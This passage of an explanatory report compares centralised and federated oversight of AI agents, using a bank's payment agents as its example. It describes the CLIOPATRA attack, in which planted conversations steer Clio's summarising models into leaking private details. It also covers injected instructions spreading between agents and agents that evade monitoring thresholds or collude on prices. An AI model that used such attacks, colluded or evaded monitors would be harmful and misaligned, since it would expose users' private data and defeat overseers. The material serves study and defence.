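Suppose the bank held 41 orders today, or 40 without the shop's. Before reporting the count, the node adds noise from the discrete Laplace distribution, which produces the whole number z with probability

Pr[z] = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) · e^(−ε|z|)

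With ε = 1, the noise is 0 in 46% of cases, +1 in 17%, −1 in 17% and something larger in the remaining 20%. The supervisor could then see the following numbers:

| Number reported | Probability without the shop's order (true count 40) | Probability with the shop's order (true count 41) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 40 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 41 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 42 | 6.3% | 17.0% |

In each row, the larger probability is about 2.7 times the smaller, which is e^1, the most the definition allows. Suppose a reader knows about the other 40 orders and thinks the shop's order is equally likely to be in the data or not. After seeing a report of 41, this reader would put the chance that the order is included at 73%. With ε = 0.1, the figure would be only 52%, but the noise would typically be about 14 orders in either direction. Noise of that size hardly matters for a count of 40,000, but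 it hides most real changes in a count of 41, including those a supervisor would want to detect.

The guarantee weakens with every report. If the same order affected 30 reports, each with ε = 1, the combined ε could reach 30, and e^30 is about ten trillion, too large to be a useful limit. The definition also protects only one record, and a shop may have many. To hide a shop with up to 20 held orders, the node would have to make the noise 20 times as wide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in Urania, their system for summarising chatbot conversations, which protects a single conversation but not everything one user has written.

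### Having a language model write a digest

Counts answer only the questions that someone thought of in advance. A written digest can also bring up problems that nobody expected. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. Applied to the payment agents' logs, the main stages would look like this:

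1. **Extraction.** A language model reads each record and answers a set question, such as what task the agent performed, leaving out private details. For the shop's payment, it might write "paid a first-time packaging supplier after the owner approved".
2. **Clustering.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar answers. It discards groups with too few records or too few accounts.
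3. **Summarising.** A second model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out private information.
4. **Privacy audit.** Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from broad categories to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right category. Anthropic's own assessment found no private information in the group descriptions Clio produced from 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic has also used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation revealed, such as a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, which it then banned.

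Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to such rich text. Clio instead uses several imperfect layers of protection, on the assumption that if a detail gets past one, another will stop it.

A digest can also mislead. In guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. The group descriptions can overstate safety issues, partly because the instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. Under federated oversight, the bank's staff could check a digest against the raw log, but the supervisor could not.

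### An attack on Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether Clio's layers hold against a deliberate attack, using a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. The test mixed 100 synthetic medical chats, each giving a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease, with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the target's chat and to influence the models that wrote the group's summary.

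The researchers ran Clio with four families of language models. For comparison, a model that guessed the disease from a list using only the known facts was right in 22% of cases.

| Models used to run Clio | Success rate when the attacker always answers | Share of chats for which the attacker answers with confidence | Share of confident answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
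| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not designed for. With the Claude models, the attack obtained a confident answer for 17% of the chats. Larger datasets made the attack harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share for the Claude models fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000, though every confident answer was still correct. Clio's final audit flagged none of the 163 group descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. A variant of the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 synthetic coding chats.

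These results show that the layers can fail together, but they do not measure how often an attack on the live system would work. The target chats were synthetic, most tests used far fewer conversations than Anthropic analyses, and the attacker knew which models Clio used.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be and listed measures it was exploring, including better filtering and restricted access to Clio. In August 2026, it published the results of a pilot in which three outside research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups wrote the questions but received only aggregated results, which Anthropic's staff had reviewed.

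Anthropic also commissioned specialists at Imperial College London to audit the pilot's results. They had two weeks to try to identify users from the published group descriptions, and identified none. They linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. It also considered whether an attacker could plant conversations, and judged this possible but far too much effort for the reward. The attacker would not know the research question or sampling period in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling and pass both automated and human review.

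Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design beforehand, and the publication of results gives them a reason to plant conversations. They argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on it being impractical to insert very large numbers of conversations, yet malicious actors reportedly do this routinely.

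The auditors examined finished results, whereas the attack changes the data before those results are produced. The audit is therefore good evidence that a reader of the published descriptions will struggle to identify anyone, but weak evidence about planted conversations. Planting text would probably be easier in the banking example, because anyone who can email an invoice to the shop can put text into the payment agent's raw log, whereas an attacker needs an account to add a conversation to Claude's data. Nobody has tested this attack on summaries of agent logs.

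### Digests with a formal guarantee

Urania produces digests similar to Clio's but with differential privacy. It groups conversations with a noisy clustering method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords alone. Because this model is not given the conversations, text planted in one can influence the summary only by changing which keywords are most frequent.

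Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. At ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. Both values of ε are far too large for the formal guarantee to mean much, so the evidence for protection at ε = 25 is experimental.

Stronger privacy makes Urania's summaries much less complete. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The share fell from 72% with the weakest privacy setting to 8% with the strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first step towards stricter privacy removed only 11% of the summaries but reduced topic coverage by 36%, which suggests that some kinds of conversation disappear early, though the researchers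 could not determine which. If unusual topics disappear first, a supervisor would lose the ones most likely to need attention.

Even so, language models that compared the summaries preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, possibly because a short list of common keywords makes them more focused. This is weak evidence that the summaries are useful, since both systems scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated how well each summary described the original conversation. Google has nonetheless applied Urania to real data in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which studies what people ask Google's models to do with images.

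A more structured summary can preserve more information. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer and works out which categories those questions need. It then publishes a synthetic table whose statistics resemble those of the real data. At ε = 1, a language model given only the published summaries answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly with SHIP, 45% with the next best method and 6% with Urania. Chen and colleagues point out that SHIP is designed for such questions, whereas Urania is meant for open exploration. They also used three levels of categories in both SHIP and the reference answers, which may favour SHIP.

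SHIP did poorly at recovering the sequence of topics in each conversation. The published table contained too many short sequences and lost the long ones, because each long sequence is too rare to survive the noise. This matters for agents because some rules depend on the order of steps, such as reading a customer file and then sending a payment. To measure how often that sequence occurs, a supervisor would do better to have each node check for it and report a count.

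A small group of researchers produced the comparisons in this field. Kairouz, of Google Research, co-authored Urania, SHIP and the attack on Clio, and each system's developers ran most of its tests.

### What metadata reveals

A node could also send the supervisor metadata without any content. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) shows how much this can reveal. It examined 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a network for encrypted communication between AI agents, without reading their messages. Two agents must both agree to a trust link before they can communicate, and a central registry stores these links and the capabilities each agent claims to have.

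Calin used a single snapshot from February 2026 to map 1,567 links between different agents. One connected group contained 412 agents, and the agents clustered far more than they would have if the links were random. The best-connected agent had 39 links. Four of the ten best-connected agents had declared no capabilities, but their position in the network still made them stand out. Many links joined agents with neighbouring addresses, which the registry assigns in order, so the addresses also indicated which agents had joined at about the same time.

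The registry listed the links, so Calin did not have to infer them from traffic. The study shows what the holder of such a list can learn, not what an outsider could infer from encrypted traffic. The metadata did not distinguish busy links from unused ones, or agents that people had installed by hand from those that had joined on their own. Calin's company runs the network, and no independent group has repeated the analysis.

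Payment metadata is a list of links too, because every entry records a payer and a payee. A month of entries from all 25 banks would show the supervisor who trades with whom, which firms depend on a single customer and which shop owner pays a clinic every Friday. Removing the invoices and payment references would not hide any of this. Replacing names with codes would hide the identities at first, but anyone who recognised a few payments could start to work out who the other payers and payees were.

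### When a summary is still personal data

Data protection law distinguishes anonymous data, to which the GDPR does not apply, from pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key separately. If the bank sends the supervisor coded payment records, the bank can still identify the shop owner. It was less clear whether the records also count as personal data for a recipient without the key.

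In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether pseudonymised data is personal data. According to the Court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español should receive compensation after the bank collapsed in 2017. It collected comments from them and passed these to a third party in pseudonymised form. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that, under the ruling, whether such data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The same records can therefore be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient.

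The ruling interprets the regulation that applies to EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines the relevant terms identically. The ruling settles what those terms meant as defined in 2025, and a later amendment could change the result.

In the banking example, the answer would depend on the supervisor's powers. If the supervisor can order the bank to hand over the key, or can match amounts and times against records from the payment network, it can probably identify a shop owner who trades under their own name. The coded records would then be personal data for the supervisor as well. A university that received the same records but had no such powers and no other payment data might be able to treat them as anonymous.

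According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court also held that an organisation's duty to tell people about the recipients of their data must be assessed from its own position when it collects the data, not the recipient's. The bank would therefore have to tell the shop owner about the supervisor even if the supervisor could never identify anyone.

Counts and digests need a similar check. Anthropic checks its own releases against three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The data should not single out one person, let anyone match it to other information about the same person, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. A daily total of 41 held orders would normally pass, but a digest that mentioned a florist's payments to a fertility clinic might fail all three, even though it named nobody.

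### How long the raw log lasts

Data minimisation also covers how long records are kept, because a record that no longer exists cannot leak. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) cites the US Federal Trade Commission's action against the alcohol delivery company Drizly as evidence that limits on how much data a company collects and how long it keeps it are part of basic security.

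Nobody can check a summary against the raw log once the log has been deleted. Suppose the bank deletes invoices and emails after 90 days but keeps metadata for five years. If fraud by the packaging supplier is discovered after six months, the metadata will still show that the agent paid €3,400 to a new payee and that the shop owner approved it, but the bank will no longer be able to establish whether a forged invoice misled the agent and the owner. A retention period therefore has to allow for how long the harm takes to discover, and it can differ from field to field.

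Oswal notes that removing an entry from a cryptographically linked log breaks the chain, and that organisations often keep such logs for years. Personal details are therefore best left out from the start. Oswal's log instead stores a fingerprint of the full record, so an auditor who later obtains the record can confirm that it matches.

Other companies hold copies too. Under a zero-retention contract, a model provider agrees not to store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. This covers only the provider's copy, so the bank's raw log, the shop's mailbox and the payment network's records remain. The provider may also still monitor for abuse or keep logs briefly, as with the no-logging terms that Chan and colleagues describe. The bank has to know these exceptions before it can tell the supervisor where copies of an invoice may exist.

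Zero retention also affects what a provider's summaries cover. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers, including those with zero-retention terms and everyone who connects to Claude through its programming interface. The 2026 pilot also excluded business customers. For Claude Code, which lets the model work on software as an agent, it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A bank would normally be a business customer, so such a summary from the model provider could cover millions of conversations and still contain nothing about the 25 payment agents.

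## What each architecture can detect

A bank's node can catch a breach that shows up in its own records, such as a payment above a limit. Harm spread thinly over many banks is harder to detect. Suppose a fraudster emails forged invoices to customers of all 25 banks, and the payment agents at each bank pay ten of them in one day. The fraudster collects 250 payments, but each bank's payment volume is only slightly higher than usual.

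### The population-scale monitoring gap

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute call this problem the "population-scale monitoring gap". An organisation may see everything its own agents do and still miss a wider pattern they are part of. Monitoring each agent more closely does not reliably help, because the fault lies in how several agents interact.

Malicious instructions can pass from one agent to the next through messages and web pages. Each organisation along the way notices at most a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to an outside service. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from a single source. A company that found one of those posts in its agent's log would have little reason to suspect that it was one of many.

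Price collusion can leave even less trace. Sellers' agents may settle on high prices by watching how rivals respond, without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not built on language models, but they also had no channel for communicating with each other. The organisations that run the agents profit from collusion, so one that owns a local node has little reason to use it to look for the pattern. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to make monitoring and data sharing compulsory.

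Other harms take a long time to appear. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and makes the final decision. The worst effects of bias in such agents may be visible only to someone who compares many companies.

Reid and colleagues propose two controls for the gap. The first is a duty on all participants to report incidents to each other, so that an organisation that discovers one can warn the rest. This works only after somebody has recognised an incident. With the forged invoices, that might not happen until a complaint comes from a shop owner whose real supplier is still waiting for the money. The second control is shared monitoring software that combines data from all participants into measures of the whole population. A marketplace could use it to look for matching price rises among supposedly independent sellers and suspend their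 agents automatically. Reid and colleagues don't specify how much data each participant would have to send, which is the main question for data minimisation.

### The forged invoices in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers can show how much the supervisor gains from each extra piece of information. Suppose each bank counts the approved payments above €2,000 that go to new payees. On an ordinary day, each bank's count is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the counts at different banks are independent. The campaign adds exactly 10 such payments at every bank.

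**Separate local alarms.** Each bank raises an alarm if its count exceeds 130, which is three standard deviations above the mean. On an ordinary day, this happens at a given bank with a probability of 0.135%. The probability of at least one false alarm among 25 banks is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)²⁵ ≈ 3.3%

During the campaign, the mean rises to 110, so the threshold is only two standard deviations away. Each bank now exceeds it with a probability of 2.28%, and the probability that at least one bank does so is

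1 − (1 − 0.0228)²⁵ ≈ 44%

**One-bit reports.** Each bank tells the supervisor only whether its count exceeds 110. On an ordinary day, each bank answers yes with a probability of 15.9%, so the supervisor expects about four yeses. During the campaign, the probability is 50%, and the supervisor expects twelve or thirteen. If the supervisor raises an alarm at ten or more, the probability of an alarm is

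Σ C(25, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 25

where p is the probability that one bank answers yes and C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 25. This gives 0.33% on an ordinary day and 88.5% during the campaign.

The sum of the counts has a mean of 2,500. The variances of independent counts add up, so its variance is 25 × 10² = 2,500 and its standard deviation is 50. The campaign adds 250 payments, or five standard deviations. If the alarm is set at 2,650, three standard deviations above the mean, the false-alarm rate is 0.135%. The campaign raises the average total to 2,750, two standard deviations above the threshold, so the supervisor catches it 97.7% of the time.

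| Method | False-alarm rate per day | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the campaign in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate local alarms | 3.3% | 12 | 44% |
| One-bit reports | 0.33% | 1.2 | 88.5% |
| Sum of the counts | 0.135% | 0.5 | 97.7% |

The comparison makes the local alarms look better than they are, because they also produce the most false alarms. To lower their combined false-alarm rate to 0.135%, each bank would need to raise its threshold to about 139, which would reduce the chance of catching the campaign to 5%. But a single yes or no from each bank gives most of the benefit of the exact counts.

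The total works well because, with n banks, the campaign's effect on it grows n times while the standard deviation grows only √n times. The same reasoning applies to days, so one bank that added up its counts over 25 days would also reach 97.7%, provided the campaign lasted that long and nothing else changed. Pooling the counts therefore lets the supervisor detect in one day what a single bank would need 25 days to detect.

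Totals are poor at detecting concentrated harm. If the fraudster instead obtained 40 extra payments at one bank and none elsewhere, that bank's own alarm would go off 84% of the time. The total would rise by less than one standard deviation, and the supervisor's alarm would go off only 1.4% of the time. The banks therefore need to keep their local alarms even if the supervisor monitors totals.

These figures depend most on the assumption that the banks' counts are independent, but paydays and holidays affect all banks at once. If the counts at every pair of banks had a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the total would rise from 2,500 to 8,500. If the supervisor then set the threshold at three of the new standard deviations above the mean, it would catch the campaign only 39% of the time. If it left the threshold at 2,650, the false-alarm rate would rise to 5%. Comparing each Friday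 with earlier Fridays would remove some of the shared variation, but a rush of orders before a storm could still look like a campaign.

A fraudster who knows the thresholds can also stay below them. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger levels of automatic brakes on shared resources from participating agents, so that they cannot learn to avoid them. Local thresholds must be in the software of all 25 banks, but the supervisor can keep the threshold for the total to itself.

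### What noise costs

Suppose the banks also want differential privacy, so they choose ε = 0.1 for each payment and use Laplace noise. The noise has scale 1/ε = 10 and variance 2 × 10² = 200. Its effect on detection depends heavily on where the banks add it.

| Noise | Variance of the total | Standard deviation | Alarm threshold | Chance of catching the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 50.0 | 2,650 | 97.7% |
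| Added once to the total | 2,500 + 200 = 2,700 | 52.0 | 2,656 | 96.5% |
| Added by each bank | 2,500 + 25 × 200 = 7,500 | 86.6 | 2,760 | 45.5% |

These figures treat the noisy total as normally distributed, which is a close approximation here. Adding noise once makes almost no difference. If each bank adds its own noise, the threshold is above the campaign's average total of 2,750, and the supervisor does about as well as with separate local alarms, but with far fewer false alarms.

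Banks might still prefer to add their own noise, because then nobody outside a bank sees its exact count. Adding noise only once, to the total, normally requires someone to know the exact total. Secure aggregation removes much of this conflict by revealing only the sum of the banks' numbers. Each bank adds a small share of noise to its count before masking it, with the shares drawn from a distribution chosen so that their sum is a single draw of Laplace noise. The supervisor sees only the noisy total and catches the campaign 96.5% of the time.

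Secure aggregation can therefore raise detection by about 50 percentage points at the same ε. Collusion remains a risk, because if the other 24 banks disclosed their figures, the last bank's small share of the noise would hardly protect its customers. The banks can guard against a few dishonest members by each adding more noise, but this reduces detection somewhat.

### Patterns that someone has specified in advance

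The theory of distributed detection explains why a total can work so well. Engineers developed it for networks of sensors, such as radar stations, that observe the same event separately and can send only short messages to a centre. In the basic problem, the designer knows how the observations behave with and without the event, and chooses what each sensor sends and how the centre combines the messages.

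A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the best possible test when both situations are fully specified. The test compares how probable the data are in each. For bank i with count xᵢ, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

[(xᵢ − 100)² − (xᵢ − 110)²] / 200 = xᵢ/10 − 10.5

Because the banks are independent, the supervisor can add up these terms:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₅)/10 − 262.5

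Only the sum of the individual counts matters for detecting this campaign, so statisticians would call it a sufficient statistic. Data minimisation does not weaken detection in this case, because a supervisor who had all 25 counts could not detect the campaign any better than one who had only the total.

However, the formula follows from the description of the campaign. Suppose the fraudster instead obtains only one payment from each bank and has all 25 sent to the same account. The total rises by 25, or half a standard deviation, and the alarm goes off 0.6% of the time. In the combined raw records, an account that no customer had paid before would appear at all 25 banks. An analyst who sorted the day's payments by payee could find it within minutes.

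Better analysis of the totals would not help, because if two sets of raw records produce the same totals, any rule that uses only the totals must give the same answer for both. A written digest from each bank would probably not help either, since each bank has only one ordinary-looking payment to describe.

Once somebody has thought of this pattern, the nodes can look for it without handing over their records. For example, they could send coded payee identifiers to a service that counts how many banks report the same new code. The banks also keep the raw logs, so the supervisor can ask about past payments as long as those logs have not been deleted. Federated oversight can therefore confirm a suspicion and search for known patterns, but it is poorly suited to discovering new ones, because someone usually has to look at records from several organisations together without knowing exactly what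 to look for.

### Evidence from money laundering

Banks already face this problem with human criminals, who pass money through accounts at several banks so that no single institution sees the whole route. In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, compared ways of detecting such schemes.

The project team generated two months of artificial transactions among 155,250 people and businesses across 29 financial institutions in six countries, then inserted two kinds of money laundering. In complex layering, money spreads out through several layers of accounts and then comes back together. In smurfing, criminals split a large sum into payments small enough to avoid reporting rules.

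In the main comparison, conventional rules at each institution served as the baseline. The team tested four ways of cooperating, each with the best-performing of three machine-learning models:

| Arrangement | What leaves the institution | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| National centres | Protected transaction records, within the country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
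| Cross-border centre | Protected transaction records, to one shared centre | About 75% | About 80% |
| Hybrid | Protected records within the country, changes to the model across borders | 70% | Over 75% |
| Fully decentralised | Only changes to the model | Slightly below 70% | 40% |

On these figures, the cross-border centre found three times as many launderers as the separate rules, but it had better software as well as shared data. In an earlier stage of the project, machine-learning models using only one institution's data found more than twice as many launderers as the rules. Much of the improvement therefore came from the models and would have been available without sharing any data.

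The fully decentralised arrangement did well at finding individual launderers. It used federated learning to train a shared model on all the institutions' data, but each institution applied the model only to its own transactions, so it could miss links between launderers at different institutions. It also reduced false positives by only 40%, the same as one of the models had achieved inside single institutions without cooperation. The detection figure is less certain than it looks, because BIS elsewhere says this arrangement found twice as many launderers as the separate rules, which would be about 50% if the rules found 25%.

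These results fit the theory for patterns that someone has specified. The team trained the models on transactions it had labelled as legal or illegal, and assumed that criminals' methods would stay the same. Under those conditions, the hybrid came within five percentage points of the cross-border centre. The centre was still clearly better at reconstructing whole networks across borders, which requires transactions from several countries. In the banking example, the equivalent would be tracing which agents passed on a malicious instruction, rather than counting how many had received one.

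Project Aurora offers little evidence on unknown patterns. One of its models looked for unusual transactions without labels, and a wider view of the data improved it only slightly. BIS attributes this mainly to the lack of tuning for each model. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts, gained the most from the wider view. Pooling the records did not help much unless the software could use those connections.

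BIS's *Project Hertha*, a later and more relevant project, measured how much detection improves when monitoring covers a whole payment system, compared with a model of banks that monitor accounts in isolation. According to AMLP Forum's *BIS Project Hertha demonstrates AI capable of detecting complex payment fraud*, the wider view improved the detection of illicit accounts by 12% and of previously unseen criminal behaviours by 26%. The theory would predict the larger gain for unseen behaviours. Both gains are much smaller than the threefold improvement in Project Aurora, and they also come from artificial data.

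Neither project tested federated oversight as such. In Project Aurora's decentralised arrangement, institutions exchanged model updates rather than reports of events. All 29 institutions also used identical data formats with no missing fields, unlike real banks. BIS itself calls for large trials with real data.

The project gives some idea of how much protecting the records reduces detection. The team had hoped to encrypt all the data in a form that could be analysed without decryption, but the encrypted files were too large to process. It therefore encrypted only identifying details, such as account numbers, and added noise to the rest. The cross-border view found about 80% of launderers without this protection and about 75% with it. As in the invoice example, moderate noise did not prevent a central body from finding a pattern it was looking for.

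### Unread logs and too many alerts

A supervisor with a central store of raw logs still has to examine them to discover anything. If the agents at each of the 25 banks carried out 40,000 actions a day, the supervisor would receive a million records daily. At one minute per record, reading them all would take about 2,100 analysts working eight hours a day. In practice, software has to choose the few records that people will read, and the others may stay unread until something goes wrong.

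A supervisor who has every record but doesn't know which pattern to look for must also accept more false alarms or a lower detection rate. Suppose the supervisor's software checks the combined records for 10,000 possible patterns every day, each with an alarm at three standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 0.135% per pattern, it would raise about 13 false alarms a day. To keep the daily chance of any false alarm down to 0.135%, the supervisor would have to raise the threshold to about 5.14 standard deviations. The original campaign, which moves the total by five standard deviations, would then trigger the alarm only 44% of the time. Separate local alarms happen to have the same detection rate, but they raise far more false alarms.

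Excessive alerts are already a problem in financial monitoring. BIS cites estimates that 90–95% of the alerts from banks' money-laundering controls are false. Banks that fear penalties also report too much to the authorities, which uses up public resources. A director of one large institution told a financial supervisor that a single manual review wipes out the economic benefit of an ordinary customer.

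Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more activity than reviewers can handle. Reviewers may then trust the automated system too much or approve requests without reading them. Sending all alerts to one central team makes saturation more likely unless the team grows with the number of agents. Federated oversight spreads the work over the banks' own staff, who can often settle a case by calling the customer. But it does not reduce the number of false alerts, and 25 overloaded teams could each dismiss their part of the same campaign.

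### Agents that report to nobody

Both architectures depend on an agent's deployer taking part in oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that people can download a model and run an agent on their own hardware or on rented cloud servers. They can also combine systems from several providers, none of which looks important enough on its own to monitor. Some people will do this for convenience or privacy, and others may do it to avoid detection. The agent then has no local node, and the central authority receives neither a raw log nor a summary.

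To reach such agents, Chan and colleagues look to companies that the agents cannot easily do without, such as compute providers, which rent out hardware. Running many agents takes a noticeable amount of computing power, and the hardware is usually cheaper to rent than to buy. A provider that notices a large deployment could ask the customer whether it consists of agents and, if so, request proof that the customer has arranged identifiers, monitoring or logs. These checks would not cover a single agent running on a shop owner's laptop.

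Tool providers can reach smaller users. Chan and colleagues describe them as "distributed enforcement mechanisms" because each can refuse to serve agents that do not meet certain conditions. For example, a bank might accept payment orders only from agents that carry an identifier from a trusted deployer. This requires no central gateway, since each provider protects its own service.

An agent can get around this by using a website as a person would. The provider could respond with tests that distinguish people from software, or ask for proof of identity before risky actions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may pass the tests, or use forged or stolen identity documents. They still expect many users to choose the official connection because it is easier and more efficient. That may be true of honest users, but fraudsters have a good reason to accept the inconvenience.

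Chan and colleagues raise serious objections to their own proposal. A few companies dominate the market for computing power, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Those companies could abuse the data, or attackers could steal it if security were poor. If tool providers accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to accept those deployers' terms, including excessive logging, even if the agents worked badly in the users' own language. A measure intended to cover decentralised agents could thus push their users towards a few central deployers, and a failure at one of these would then affect more people.

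Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. Tool providers could require identifiers only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and regulators could focus on businesses instead of private users. The law could also consider identifiers and logs when assigning liability for harm, which would give people who run their own agents a reason to adopt them without losing access to services. Voluntary standards would allow experiments, although they accept that these would reveal little about malicious users. An independent body could issue identifiers for free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with the certificates that secure websites.

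Two years later, Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for such identifiers exist but that no widely trusted body issues them. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to identify agents that other people run. Without identifiers, even counting is unreliable. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. An alarm triggered by ten separate reports is unreliable if one person can send all ten. The open internet also has no platform between participants that could naturally take on population-level monitoring.

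In the banking example, the supervisor can partly avoid the problem by using the bank's payment records, rather than agent logs, for a daily count of all first-time payments. This count would include payments made by agents that report to nobody. If a shop owner's private agent pays a forged invoice through the bank's ordinary website, the payment will be missing from every agent log but will still appear in the bank's records. Those records will not show that an agent made the payment or what the invoice contained.

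## Surveillance and insider access

A supervisor who can trace forged invoices through 25 banks, or anyone else who obtains the records, can also follow an innocent shop owner's suppliers, debts and medical bills. Chan and colleagues observe that agents may be easier to monitor than people because their activity passes through deployers, and warn that governments or deployers could abuse this to watch people's private lives. Under federated oversight, the supervisor no longer holds a copy of the raw logs, but each bank still keeps its own.

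### Who can read, infer and alter what

*Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to set out such risks. It presents a design for a federated learning system for police agencies and lists what each party can observe directly, infer and influence. A regional hub, for instance, receives each agency's changes to the model, the number of examples behind them and the times at which the agency took part. It never receives a case file, but it can still infer which agencies have the most cases, and a long absence may suggest that an agency is running a sensitive operation. Encrypting the changes does not prevent that last inference, because the timing remains visible.

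The list concerns police data and is based on reasoning rather than observed attacks. The paper's experiment, a simulation with public malware data, tested how reliably the hub held back restricted contributions and how much doing so reduced accuracy. The same three questions still apply to agent records. In the table below, the central operator is the supervisor, and "the state" means other public bodies, such as the police. The local employer is a bank that also gives agents to its staff, for example to answer customers' letters. The local administrator is the technician who runs that bank's node.

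| Party | Can read under centralised oversight | Can read under federated oversight | Can infer | Can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Records from all 25 banks, through one demand to the supervisor | Summary reports, and the raw log of each bank that receives a demand | Who trades with whom, who is in debt, who pays a clinic | The law on what operators must record and keep |
| Central operator | All raw logs | Summary reports | From raw logs, the same as the state; from summaries, which banks have unusual activity | The shared rules, and any records it holds |
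| The operator's staff | Whatever their accounts can open | Summary reports | From raw logs, the private affairs of someone they know | Records and settings, if they have administrator rights |
| An intruder | The whole central store | One bank's raw log per break-in | The same as the organisation that the intruder entered | Whatever the stolen account can change |
| A litigant with a court order | Whatever the court makes the supervisor produce | Whatever the court makes each bank produce | Habits and, from stray details, identities | The deletion schedule |
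| A local employer | Any copies that the bank keeps | The full raw log of its staff's agents | How fast someone works and what worries them | Local settings, including what the node records about staff |
| A local administrator | Any copies that the bank keeps | The bank's raw log | The private affairs of customers and colleagues | Local records and software |

The table leaves out people who extract private details from published summaries, as in the attack on Clio. An administrator who rewrites or deletes records also poses a different problem from one who reads them, because guarding against tampering requires proof that the records are complete.

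The architecture also affects who notices a search. Under federated oversight, a supervisor who wants one shop's records has to ask the bank, so the bank learns whom the supervisor suspects. A central supervisor can search its own store without telling anyone. This keeps an investigation secret, but also means nobody outside will notice if an analyst looks up a former partner. Withanage and colleagues take care to protect this kind of secrecy. Their regional hub does not report to the national level which contributions it withheld, because that would reveal that the region handles restricted cases.

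### One large store or 25 small ones

Suppose the payment agents have produced ten million records. The supervisor could keep them all in one store with a 1% chance of a breach each year, or each bank could keep 400,000 of them in its own store with a 3% chance each year. These figures are invented, and the banks' rate is higher because the example assumes that smaller organisations have weaker security. A breach exposes every record in the store.

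The expected loss is the number of records multiplied by the chance of a breach:

- Central store: 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 records a year
- Local stores: 25 × 400,000 × 0.03 = 300,000 records a year

If breaches at different banks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁵ ≈ 53%

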